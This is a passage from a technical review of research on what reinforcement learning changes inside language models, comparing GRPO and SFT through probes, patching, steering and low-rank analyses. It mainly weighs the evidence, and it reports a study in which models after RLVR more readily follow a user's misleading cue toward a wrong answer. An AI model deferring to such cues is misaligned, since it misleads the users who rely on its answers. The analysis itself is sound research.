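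Simple rules could not reproduce those selections. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the starting model 0.3 times, so the researchers made the starting model write "Wait" whenever it began a new section straight after a formula. Its accuracy fell to 4.5%. The trained model evidently writes "Wait" in useful places as well as more often, and most of its substitutions in newly solved problems were ordinary changes of wording anyway.

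With 256 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 61.6% of the problems, the GRPO version 61.4%, and the mixture of the two 67.5%. The mixture's lead over the GRPO version is statistically reliable, but its lead over the starting model could be due to chance. Pass@k can therefore understate what training added, because the trained model's narrower range of answers offsets some of the benefit of its better choices.

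### Thirteen versions of one small model

Most of these comparisons look only at the text a model produces before and after training. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked the answers and internal states of OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, across 13 saved versions from one RLVR run. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%.

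They took problems that the model had solved, planted an error in an early step of the solution (for example, by adding 3 to a number) and let the model continue. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to distinguish the corrupted solutions from the clean ones at a later step. They measured its success by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random corrupted solution a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. When the error was an added 3, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 in all 13 versions, without a clear trend. It varied even less for two other kinds of error.

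A second probe, trained to distinguish early versions of the model from late ones, scored 0.93 at the token of the final answer but was close to guessing in the middle of the reasoning. Bangera and Gupta infer that training changed the model's output but not how it represents mistakes internally. The second probe's score at the final answer makes the flat result more believable, because it shows that the method can detect a change from training.

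The study is small, though. The pass@256 figures appear to come from 128 problems, in which case the rise is from 121 solved problems to 124. The earliest version already had 200 steps of training, so the study would miss any rapid change at the start, such as the one in the experiment by Soubki and colleagues, where features levelled off after about five updates. The improvement to be explained is also only 3.3 points.

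A probe can show that a model contains information, but not whether the model uses it. Training could make a model act on signs of an error more often without changing how well a probe detects those signs. The probe's unchanged performance is therefore evidence against the idea that training builds a better error detector, but it can't show whether the existing detector has more influence on the answer after training.

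### Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

If reinforcement learning mostly redirects existing abilities, it should leave more of the model intact than SFT does. The crosscoder results of Shi and colleagues suggested that it does, and several other comparisons agree. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* measured how far training on science questions degraded existing circuits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. SFT learned the new task faster, but reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuits and the earlier abilities. However, reinforcement learning may also have learned less of the new task, which could explain why it changed the model less. A fair comparison would stop both methods at the same accuracy on the new task.

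Rajani, Gema and colleagues, in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained one model on the same mathematics problems with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then compared the parameters. SFT changed the parameters more, and it led to larger gains in mathematics and greater harm to other skills. Both methods made their largest changes to the query and key weights, which determine which earlier tokens an attention head reads. SFT also changed the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers more than reinforcement learning did. The researchers suspected that these feed-forward changes had damaged the model's factual knowledge, but freezing parts of the model during training gave mixed results.

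The contrast between reinforcement learning and SFT is clear in the models' answers. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 solutions to each problem and grouped similar ones. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME 2024, reinforcement learning cut the average number of distinct wrong solutions from 88.2 to 46.1 and of distinct correct ones from 4.4 to 3.3. SFT on a stronger model's solutions raised the number of distinct correct ones from 4.4 to 22.2 and left most of the wrong ones in place. The fall in distinct correct solutions under reinforcement learning is stronger evidence of narrowing than the fall in wrong ones, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will naturally make fewer kinds of mistake, while the number of correct answers rose.

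This narrowing is compatible with the greater internal diversity that Zhang, Hao and colleagues reported. They compared edge scores between answers to different questions, whereas Matsutani and colleagues compared answers to the same question. A model could use one method for each problem and still use more varied circuits across problems.

### The choice of a token has an internal cause

The model writes "Wait" because its components have raised that word's logit. If the trained model writes "Wait" after a sum that may count some cases twice, and the starting model writes "So", then something inside the trained model responds differently to the same text, perhaps a stronger connection from a circuit that detects double counting. In that case, the first and third positions would both be right about this token, since the stronger connection would have caused the better choice.

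The swapping experiments can't settle whether stronger circuits cause the gains. The trained model computes each borrowed token with its whole network, including every edge that training strengthened or weakened. The experiments therefore show where in the text the gain arises, but not which components produce it.

These findings make a broad strengthening less plausible as the explanation. If the two models give nearly the same probabilities at 83% to 98% of positions, stronger connections at those positions have little visible effect on what the model writes. Zhang, Hao and colleagues averaged their scores over all the tokens in the opening part of an answer, so their figures can't show whether the rise occurs where the models disagree. It would be easy to compute separate averages for positions where the models agree and where they disagree. A rise concentrated where they disagree would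 fit the driver hypothesis much better than a uniform rise.

Similar scores from power sampling and GRPO don't show that training added no new circuitry, because the two methods can reach those scores in different ways. In the example with steps A and B, power sampling identifies A as the step with the more probable continuation by generating continuations and comparing them. A trained model has to choose A before it has generated any continuation. To do so reliably, it needs some internal computation that predicts which first steps turn out well. The starting model may not have had that computation, or may not have connected it to the choice of step. Training could therefore have built new circuitry even if all it did was reproduce the power distribution.

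### Whether longer training goes further

The claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new also depends on how much training researchers have tried. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger training runs could take a model beyond the abilities it started with. When they sampled 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8, pass@k improved slightly, but the starting model still scored higher at large k.

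Some researchers claim that reinforcement learning does extend a model's abilities. Liu and colleagues state in the subtitle of *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues list the paper among the works on this side of the debate. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its full title that a curriculum can take a model beyond the base model. A curriculum could plausibly help because GRPO learns nothing from problems the model never solves. If easier problems first raise the success rate on a harder one from zero to 1%, about half of groups of 64 answers will contain a correct one, and training on the harder problem can begin.

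Matsutani and colleagues included the model from the *ProRL* project in their comparison. It was trained from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions from 82.2 to 22.6, while the number of distinct correct ones barely changed, from 22.2 to 22.5. On AIME 2025, the number of distinct correct solutions fell from 14.4 to 7.0. So even long training mostly removed wrong solutions on these two exams. But these counts measure the variety of solutions, not the number of problems solved, and the starting model had already seen many worked solutions in competition mathematics. New abilities would be easier to recognise on tasks that the starting model never solves in thousands of attempts and that guessing is very unlikely to solve.

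## What the sampling-temperature experiment shows

The main results of Zhang and colleagues come from models that other groups had trained, so they could not control what differed between training runs. They later trained a model twice themselves, changing only the sampling temperature between runs, to test whether the internal changes drive the gains or are by-products. This experiment appears in an appendix to the January 2026 version of their paper. The first version, from September 2025, doesn't include it and bases its explanation on the four pairs of published models alone.

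### Two runs from one starting model

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K using the variant of GRPO from *DAPO* (2025). The model sampled four answers to each question, of at most 200 tokens each. One run sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and the other at 1.0, with the same reward scheme. During training, the researchers tracked accuracy, activation intensity, information complexity and kurtosis.

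The run at temperature 0.6 ended at 51.2% accuracy and the run at 1.0 at about 36.5%. At 0.6, intensity peaked and complexity rose around steps 100 to 120. The run at 1.0 showed the expected internal pattern less clearly. Zhang and colleagues infer that stronger and more varied circuits help produce the gain in accuracy rather than merely accompany it.

The direction of the result fits poorly with one part of their explanation, the exploration argument. If varied answers strengthen circuits, sampling at a temperature of 1.0 should have strengthened them more than sampling at 0.6. There may be a best level of variety below 1.0, but two temperatures are too few to find it.

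### What the model may have learned under a 200-token limit

Both final accuracies are low for this model. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives GSM8K scores of 86.7% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 79.1% for its base model, which had no instruction training. Even after further training on GSM8K, the better of the two runs was 35.5 points below the model's published score.

The limit on length is the most likely reason. Instruction-tuned models tend to restate the question and explain each step, so their answers can reach the 200-token limit before giving the final result that the checker looks for. Suppose 86.7% of finished answers are correct and every unfinished answer counts as wrong. The model would then score 51.2% if it finished 59% of its answers, and 36.5% if it finished 42%. A difference in how often the two models finish could therefore explain the whole gap between the runs,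 even if they were equally good at arithmetic. The real relationship is less simple, because harder problems need longer solutions and a model that writes less may make more mistakes.

In this setting, GRPO would directly train the model to be brief. If four answers have equally sound reasoning, but two run into the limit before finishing and earn nothing, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The update makes the short answers more likely and the long ones less likely, but contains no information about how to solve the problem.

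*DAPO* describes this problem in training with a limit of 20,480 tokens, about a hundred times higher. It warns that penalizing answers for hitting the limit can punish sound reasoning and add noise to the reward. Leaving those answers out of the update raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%.

If the model mostly learned to finish in time, the experiment is a good example of the third position, that training changes how a model uses abilities it already has. The accuracy at the first step would show how much the model could improve under the limit, but the written account doesn't include it. Testing both trained models again without the limit would be more informative. If both scored close to 86.7%, the gap of nearly 15 points would have little to do with mathematical ability.

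Learning to be brief could also raise intensity without strengthening any circuit. Formulaic openings contribute very little to intensity, as in Mistral's answers at the shortest cut. If a model learns to skip them and start calculating at once, the text that the researchers score contains fewer of these tokens. Its average intensity would then rise even if it processed every calculation as before.

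The starting model also complicates the comparison with the main study. Zhang and colleagues call it the "initial SFT model", but according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the developers of the Qwen2.5 instruction models followed SFT with DPO on about 150,000 pairs of answers, then with online reinforcement learning using GRPO. That last stage had probably already changed the circuits before the experiment began, whereas the main study compared models from before and after it. The comparison between temperatures is not biased by this, because both runs began from the same model.

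### Setting the temperature does not set the circuits

The experiment would be a poor test of the driver hypothesis even without a limit on length. The researchers chose the temperature, but they did not choose the strength of the circuits, which changed as a result of training. Both explanations from the beginning therefore still apply, with one more arrow in front:

Driver: temperature → training → changed circuits → higher accuracy

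By-product: temperature → training → changed circuits, and separately training → higher accuracy

When a gardener moves potted tomato plants from shade into sun, the fruit ripens faster and the paint on the pots fades. Moving the pots, even if they are chosen at random, shows that sunlight causes both changes, but not that faded paint ripens tomatoes. To test that, the gardener would have to repaint some of the pots in the sun.

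A simple linear model shows what information is missing. Let $a$ be the difference in intensity between the two runs, $b$ the gain in accuracy from each unit of intensity, and $c$ the effect of temperature on accuracy by every route that bypasses intensity. The difference in accuracy is then

$$\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = ab + c = 14.7 \text{ points}$$

The experiment measures $a$ and the total, but not $b$ or $c$. Its measurements are consistent with intensity accounting for all 14.7 points (if $c$ is zero), none of them (if $b$ is zero), or anything in between. The value of $b$ could even be negative if $c$ were large enough.

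Economists and epidemiologists sometimes estimate $b$ from a design like this, with temperature serving as what they call an instrumental variable. They have to assume that $c$ is zero, meaning that temperature affects accuracy only by changing intensity. This assumption, known as the exclusion restriction, can be reasonable when the variable that researchers change is unlikely to affect the outcome in other ways. It is hard to justify here because sampling temperature also determines which answers the model learns from.

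### Other routes from temperature to accuracy

A higher temperature causes more random errors. Suppose a model sampling at a temperature of 1.0 has a 0.1% chance at each position of writing a token that ruins the solution. Over 200 tokens, the chance of at least one such error is 18%. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 leaves the model's parameters and circuits unchanged but reduces the chance to about 0.001% at each position and 0.2% over the whole answer.

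Slips matter during testing as well as training. In Karan and Du's tests, lowering the temperature alone raised one untrained model's score by more than the gap between these two runs' accuracies (51.2% and 36.5%). The two accuracies are therefore comparable only if both models answered the test questions at the same temperature.

Temperature also changes how much the rewards vary within a group. One might expect the more varied rewards at 1.0 to give a noisier signal and so explain the worse result, but under GRPO a wider spread can just as easily help. Suppose a model chooses between a method that always works and one that never does. The size of GRPO's push towards the working method, measured on the difference between the two logits, is then equal to the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

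| Correct answers out of four | Push towards the working method |
|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 0 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 |

If the model chooses the working method 95% of the time, only 19% of groups are mixed and the average push is 0.08. At 50%, where the rewards vary most, these figures rise to 88% and 0.40. No group pushes in the wrong direction in either case.

DAPO removes most of this difference by discarding uniform groups and sampling more questions until the batch is full. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes this step as a remedy for the instability that zero gradients cause. Among mixed groups alone, the average push is 0.44 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. But the filter would also make the two models learn from different selections of GSM8K questions. If the model answers a question correctly almost every time at 0.6 but only four times in five at 1.0, that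 question will seldom pass the filter in the 0.6 run and often pass it in the 1.0 run.

The developers of Qwen2.5 evidently consider varied rewards useful. In their GRPO stage, they prioritized questions whose answers received widely differing scores, to make learning more effective. *DAPO* likewise treats too little variety as a greater danger than too much, because groups of nearly identical answers limit exploration.

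The spread in rewards helps training when answers differ in method and only one method works, because GRPO then trains the model to prefer that method. But if two answers use the same sound method and one contains a random slip, GRPO also penalizes the sound steps in that answer. With only four answers in a group, much of this noise does not cancel. Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 increases both kinds of spread, and the total variance of the rewards does not show which kind contributes more.

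The two runs also differ in a way that depends on the training software. PPO and its variants compare each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. If a token has a probability of 30% at temperature 1.0 and there is only one alternative, the model writes it about 20% of the time at 0.6. Software that ignores temperature when it computes the update would still use 30%, so it would update a slightly different policy from the one that produced the answers, a mismatch that doesn't occur in the run at 1.0. Software that adjusts for temperature divides the logits by 0.6, which makes the gradient with respect to each logit about 1.67 times as large for the same probabilities and advantage. Many optimizers compensate for a constant factor, but the limit on how far a token's probability may move in one update would still take effect at different points in the two runs.

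### Temperature can change the scores directly

Some of the difference in intensity might come from how the measure responds to confidence. The loss used to compute the edge scores uses the model's unmodified probabilities, which correspond to a temperature of 1.0, but the reward during training depends on text sampled at the temperature set for training.

Suppose each model learns to write the right token 99% of the time at some point in a solution. At a temperature of 1.0, the right token's logit has to exceed its competitor's by 4.6. At 0.6, a margin of 2.8 is enough, because the sampler sharpens the probabilities. The two models now behave identically during training, but the unmodified probability of the right token is 99% in one and only 94% in the other. A component that supplies half of the margin gets these scores when the text contains the right token:

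$$T = 1.0:\quad 0.010 \times 2.30 = 0.023$$

$$T = 0.6:\quad 0.060 \times 1.38 = 0.082$$

The model trained at 0.6 scores more than three times as high, although its component contributes less to the logit. The example shows that temperature could raise intensity through the model's confidence while raising accuracy by reducing slips, as in the by-product diagram. Real training may not settle at these margins, and Zhang and colleagues' curves may reflect something else. Matching tokens by their unmodified probability before comparing the scores would remove the effect of confidence on them.

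### Two runs and a choice of windows

The experiment has only two runs, so any quantity that differs between them has a correlation of 1 or −1 with accuracy. Intensity was higher in the more accurate run, but the share of finished answers may also have been higher, and there were probably fewer random slips. The correlation therefore cannot show which of these differences matter.

The written account mentions no repeated runs with different random seeds and gives no error bars. The gap in accuracy is too large to come from the choice of test questions. If the researchers used all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, the standard error of the difference would be about two points. But that doesn't measure how much the result would vary if they retrained the model at the same temperature. Small groups and a tight limit could make training unstable, and the model might quickly learn to finish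 its answers in one run but take much longer to learn this in another.

Other details of training can have effects of this size. *DAPO* reports that changes to the algorithm raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50% on the same base model. *Tricks or Traps?*, a review of reinforcement learning methods for reasoning, finds that differences in settings, data and starting models have led researchers to conflicting conclusions about which techniques work. A comparison that uses one model, one dataset and one pair of temperatures could easily give a different result with others.

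The internal measurements are more vulnerable to chance than the accuracies because of how Zhang and colleagues selected them. They concentrated on the period when accuracy rose fastest and marked each metric's highest or lowest value, depending on which direction their hypothesis predicted. The highest of ten purely random readings is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a peak is evidence of a trend only if it stands out from the ordinary variation between steps.

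The windows also cover different steps in the two runs, 60 to 120 in one and 40 to 100 in the other. At a temperature of 0.6, intensity peaks and complexity rises at around steps 100 to 120, so comparing both runs over steps 40 to 100 would leave out most of that evidence. Separate windows are defensible, since the runs may learn at different speeds and the researchers wanted to see what happens inside the model while it improves. But the choice of windows then depends on the outcome that the metrics are supposed to explain. Averaging over the same steps in both runs, or fixing a rule for choosing the windows before looking at the curves, would be less open to this objection.

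Timing could count against the driver hypothesis. If most of the gain in accuracy came before intensity began to rise, higher intensity could not have caused it. If intensity fell after its peak while accuracy held steady, the model evidently did not need the higher intensity to keep its gain. If intensity rose before accuracy, that would be weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because a by-product can also appear early.

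### What both explanations predict

The experiment gives some support to the driver hypothesis, because the result could have contradicted it. If accuracy had risen much more at temperature 1.0 while intensity and complexity rose only at 0.6, it would have been hard to argue that those changes produce the gain. Instead, the two runs suggest that temperature affects both the internal metrics and accuracy, and that the metrics move in the expected direction in the run that learns more.

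The by-product hypothesis predicts much the same result. If training changes the circuits and improves the answers separately, a setting that makes training less effective will probably weaken both effects. In the toy policy of Soubki and colleagues, for example, a setting that slowed the shift towards high-quality actions would also slow the spread of the irrelevant trait. A fast run would therefore have more of the trait and more reward than a slow one.

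How much the result should change anyone's mind depends on how much better one hypothesis predicts it than the other. If the outcome had a probability of 80% under the driver hypothesis and 60% under the by-product hypothesis, someone who had considered the two equally likely should raise the probability of the driver hypothesis from 50% to 57%. The exact figures are a matter of judgement, but the experiment would be strong evidence only if the outcome were quite unlikely under the by-product hypothesis, and nothing about that hypothesis makes it unlikely.

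## Experiments that transplant or remove what training changed

Changing the sampling temperature altered the whole training run, so Zhang and colleagues could not tell which effect of the change raised accuracy. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing something inside the model after training instead.

### Moving internal states between models

Ordinary activation patching copies a state from one prompt to another within a single model, while cross-model patching copies it from one model to another on the same prompt. The researcher runs the trained model on a text, saves the output of one component, and substitutes it for the output of the same component when the starting model runs on that text. This works because the two models have the same components, and because fine-tuning usually changes them so little that the rest of the starting model can still use the imported state. Researchers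 report the share of the gain from training that the patch recovers. They can also copy a state from the starting model into the trained model to measure how much of the gain the trained model loses.

Prakash and colleagues applied this method in 2024 to entity tracking, or following the state of people or objects through a text. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) reports that fine-tuning in that study improved entity tracking but largely preserved the circuit the original model used for it. That finding concerns fine-tuning in general, not reinforcement learning.

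A patch close to the output can recover a large share of the difference between two models while explaining little about its cause. The state after the last layer determines the next token, so copying it recovers the whole difference, whatever its cause. A state from layer 20 likewise contains the results of everything the trained model did in layers 1 to 19. Recovering a large share is most informative when the patch is small and other patches of the same size recover much less.

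### Steering a starting model towards reasoning steps

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make starting models behave like their trained versions by adding a few vectors to the residual stream. They sorted the sentences in each trained model's answers into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking. They then ran the trained model's text through the starting model to find the positions where the two models predicted different next tokens. For each category, they trained a vector that made the trained model's token more likely when added about 37% of the way through the starting model's layers.

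During the test, the starting model writes the answer while the trained model processes the same text. The researchers intervene only when the two models would write different tokens. They find the category that is most active in the trained model's internal state and add the matching vector to the starting model, which then picks the token itself.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the four pairs trained only with reinforcement learning. All four started from Qwen2.5 base models.

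| Size | Test | Starting model | With steering | Trained model | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | GSM8K | 25.0 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 83% |
| | MATH-500 | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 51.9 | 68.1 | 74.7 | 71% |
| | MATH-500 | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| 7B | GSM8K | 71.5 | 90.7 | 93.4 | 88% |
| | MATH-500 | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| 32B | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
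| | MATH-500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |

When a third set of 1,000 competition problems is included, steering recovers 76% of the gain on average. For four models trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the average over the same three tests is 8%. (The paper gives 11%, which matches the average over GSM8K and MATH-500 alone.) Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while SFT on another model's solutions teaches new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may simply capture the effects of SFT less well.

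Small models and easy problems inflate the 76% average. On the hard problems in the third set, steering recovered 107% of the gain for the smallest model, which had gained less than 10 points, but only 49% for both the 7B and the 32B model.

Some of the gap that steering closes may have little to do with reasoning. The 32B starting model scored 69.5% on GSM8K, below both the 7B model's score and the 79.1% that Qwen's developers report for a 3B base model. It probably lost many points because the prompt was unsuitable or its answers were unfinished. Steering could recover those points by moving the model towards the trained model's usual way of answering.

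The controls are good, though, and show that both the directions and the timing matter. Averaged over GSM8K and MATH-500, the full procedure recovered about 77% for the 1.5B and 32B pairs. Choosing the category at random cut this to between 20% and 28%. Random directions of the same length made both models worse than no steering at all. Steering at random positions made the 1.5B model worse and recovered 28% for the 32B model.

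The main difficulty is that the trained model still determines where to steer and which vector to use. Steering is applied at 5% to 12% of tokens, similar to the share of tokens in the swapping experiments. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few interventions cannot carry the answers, but in principle they could. One choice among 15 categories carries up to 3.9 bits, so three choices are enough to specify a whole number below 1,000, which takes only 10 bits. The vectors probably don't work as such a code, since each one has to suit many different sentences. But the timing still comes from the complete trained network, as the borrowed tokens did in the swapping experiments. The experiment therefore shows that a starting model can carry out many of the right steps when the trained model sets the timing, but it doesn't explain how the trained model learned to do so.

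### A direction found before training

Gupta and Gupta studied what a model does when a passage in the prompt contradicts a fact it has memorized. To guide their intervention, they first averaged the internal states of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, before any training, on questions where it followed the passage and subtracted the average for questions where it followed its memory. They then trained nine versions of the model with GRPO, SFT or DPO.

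Adding this direction to the starting model raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 46.7% to 56.9%. The DPO version reached 75.9% on the same questions, so the direction recovered 35% of the gain from DPO. Random directions of equal length had no such effect. Adding the direction more strongly recovered 40%, but changed the next-token probabilities by more than the limit the researchers had set.

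Subtracting the direction from the DPO version reduced the share to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% for a random direction. The 42.5% is below the starting model's 46.7% (although the two sets of questions may differ slightly), so the subtraction seems to have removed more than DPO had added. This makes it weaker evidence about the gain, because subtracting a direction for following the passage should make a model follow it less whether or not training strengthened that direction. The subtracted vector was also large, about half the average length of the model's internal state, and the share of answers that did not clearly follow either source was 41% instead of 27%.

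The two reinforcement learning (GRPO) versions that the researchers trained more than once gained only 0.6 and 1.7 points on average in following the passage, which left little improvement to explain. One of them did improve by 12 points on the question-answering score that it was trained to raise. The researchers also removed each of the model's 336 attention heads, one at a time. The eight heads with the largest effect in the starting model were also the top eight in both GRPO versions, and seven of them remained in the top eight after DPO. So DPO changed the model's behavior a lot, but the model still relied on nearly the same heads.

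### Swapping attention across a reinforcement learning stage

The most direct transplant between versions of a model from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning was done to study a flaw, not a gain. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is B. The models came from two openly published families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, which are trained with DPO and then RLVR. In 12 of 13 comparisons, the cue raised the probability of the wrong option more after RLVR than before it.

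The researchers then tested whether attention accounts for this increase. An attention pattern consists of the weights a head gives to each earlier token. They ran the DPO version of a model with the RLVR version's attention patterns in six middle layers, and vice versa, leaving all other computation unchanged. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, swaps in both directions moved the cue's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. The method does not require training a vector or choosing an intervention strength.

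The researchers had decided in advance that the six middle layers should move the effect more than twice as far as any control set of layers. Tulu failed this test because random sets that included layer 17, which contains an important head, moved the effect by 63% to 74%. In a second round, the researchers excluded that layer, and all 20 random sets for each model moved the effect by less than 30%. They decided on the exclusion after seeing the first results on the same questions, so the second round is weaker evidence than passing the original test would have been.

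Gupta and colleagues also copied some of the pretrained model's weights for the most important heads into finished models, which then followed cues about as often as before. Differences in those weights therefore do not cause the difference in this behavior between the pretrained and finished models. The heads may behave differently because they receive different input from the rest of the network.

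This experiment supports one part of the driver view. Reinforcement learning changed how information moves through an existing network, and that change accounts for much of a change in behavior. But the behavior is a harmful side effect, and nobody has shown that the same attention patterns produce the gains in accuracy.

### Tic-Tac-Toe: a large change in one place, the decision in another

The largest internal change after training may not be the one that causes the gains. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train small models to choose the best move in Tic-Tac-Toe, which has 5,478 legal positions. The trained models chose a best move in 27% to 76% of cases. The untrained models did so in 0.4% to 8.0%, even when forced to use the required answer format.

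In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the biggest reorganization was around layer 12 of 28. Nagar and Tan made a two-dimensional map of that layer's features and measured how well different properties of the board separated along the map's main axis. They used the F statistic, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. F fell from 5,285 to 316 for whose turn it was, rose from 274 to 2,330 for how far the game had progressed, and rose only from 82 to 194 for the tactical situation, such as having to block the opponent.

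The map shows only prominent information, so the model may contain information that the map leaves out. Probes on the raw internal states identified the turn and the stage of the game perfectly both before and after training. They identified the tactical situation with an AUROC of 0.861 before training and 0.856 after it. Nagar and Tan conclude that GRPO reorganized existing information without adding any.

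They then copied internal states between pairs of similar boards with different best moves. Without copying, the model chose the other board's best move in 10 of 100 pairs. Copying the other board's state at layer 25 raised this to 66, while copying an unrelated board's state produced only 12. Copying the other board's state at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Pushing the middle-layer state along the direction for whose turn it was did not change the move either, although random pushes of the same size disrupted it.

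This is some evidence that the reorganization in the middle layers is a by-product, but the patches moved states between boards, not between the models before and after training. They also changed only the position where the model gives its answer. Later layers could still get information about the original board from other positions, so a patch at layer 13 might fail even if the middle layers' computation was essential. The strong effect at layer 25 is unsurprising because that layer is so close to the output.

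Another limitation of the steering test is that it used the direction for whose turn it was, which had become less prominent in the middle layers. Steering along the direction for the stage of the game, which had become much more prominent, would have been a more relevant test of whether the new organization contributes to the better moves.

### Keeping only part of the weight update

Other experiments transplant parameter changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning leaves some of a model's parameters unchanged even when it could update all of them.

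The changes reinforcement learning makes also tend to follow a pattern. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026), for example, the updates to the middle and late layers were concentrated in a few directions.

In a low-rank update, a layer learns to respond to only a few new patterns in its input, and it adds one fixed pattern to its output for each. Any change $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix is a sum of such pairs, which researchers can sort by size:

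$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \cdots$$

The vector $v_1$ is the input pattern that produces the largest response, $u_1$ is the matching output pattern, and $\sigma_1$ is the strength of the response. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the first pair in each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the starting model. They report that this recovers over 99% of the gains from reinforcement learning. Models trained by SFT needed many more pairs.

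However, the 99% is a ratio of accuracies, not a share of the gain. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning, apparently starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their scores, given in percent in the table, show how much this distinction matters.

| Test | Starting model | Trained model | First pair only |
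|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard questions in many subjects) | 45.0 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.6 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 78.7 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| SafetyBench | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.2 |

On MMLU-Pro, the model with only the first pair reaches 94% of the trained model's accuracy, but the starting model already reaches 85%, so the first pair recovers only 58% of the gain. MMLU-Pro is not a mathematics test, and the share of the gain may well be higher in mathematics, but a ratio of accuracies cannot show that.

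Because the researchers enlarge the first pair, the experiment also does more than restore part of the update. Suppose an update has one pair of strength 3 and a hundred pairs of strength 1. Its overall size is $\sqrt{9+100}$, or about 10.4. To match this size, the researchers would multiply the first pair by about 3.5, which moves the new model much further in that direction than training did. According to Ye and colleagues, the first pair would be too small to have an effect without this step.

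Enlarging the first pair probably caused the damage on the other tests. Ye and colleagues infer that the remaining pairs preserve a model's other abilities. But the starting model, which has none of the update, scores higher on MMLU, IF-Eval and SafetyBench than the model with the first pair, so the enlarged pair must itself lower these scores. The remaining pairs might counteract this harm in the trained model, or the harm might appear only because the researchers made the pair so large.

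Cai and colleagues also tested other pairs separately. The first pair worked best, but several others still improved reasoning substantially. If different changes to the weights can each produce part of the same gain, they may all be pushing the model towards a way of answering that it was already capable of, which would fit the third position well.

Ye and colleagues also applied the idea during training. Every 10 steps of GRPO, they discarded everything except the enlarged first pair and continued from there. The training reward stayed clearly below that of ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on test problems was only slightly lower. Part of an ordinary update may therefore raise the reward on the training problems without helping much on new ones. An internal measure that responds to the whole update would also include that part.

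Some researchers train a small addition from scratch instead of cutting down a finished update. Venhoff and colleagues cite work by Ward and colleagues in which adapters with one pair of vectors per weight matrix recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance. Hu and colleagues report that Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors for a base model's layers and found that the improvements were spread across the network. These results show that a small change can be enough to improve performance, but not that ordinary reinforcement learning makes the same change.

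None of this work measured edge scores, although measuring them would test the driver view with little extra effort. If a model with only the first pair kept most of the gain in mathematics but its activation intensity stayed at the starting level, that part of the gain would not require a rise in intensity.

### Gains from false rewards

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Shao and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially on standard mathematics tests after reinforcement learning with random or incorrect rewards. Such rewards contain no useful information about which answers are right, so the models must already have had the means to improve.

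One explanation is contamination, meaning that the model's pretraining data contained the test problems and their answers. When Yan and colleagues gave models only the beginning of each test problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often completed the problem and gave the right answer, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B showed no sign of having memorized the problems. During training with incorrect rewards, the Qwen model also became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text. This is what one would expect if training made the model recall answers more readily without improving its understanding of the problems.

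Yan and colleagues patched states from the trained model into the starting model, one layer at a time, to locate the change. States from the feed-forward blocks recovered more accuracy than those from attention heads. Recovery was high from the early layers through layer 20, then dropped sharply at layer 21. The researchers propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of an answer and that later layers adapt to this signal. Patching earlier layers recovered about as much accuracy as patching layers 18 to 20, so the proposal also depends on other measurements.

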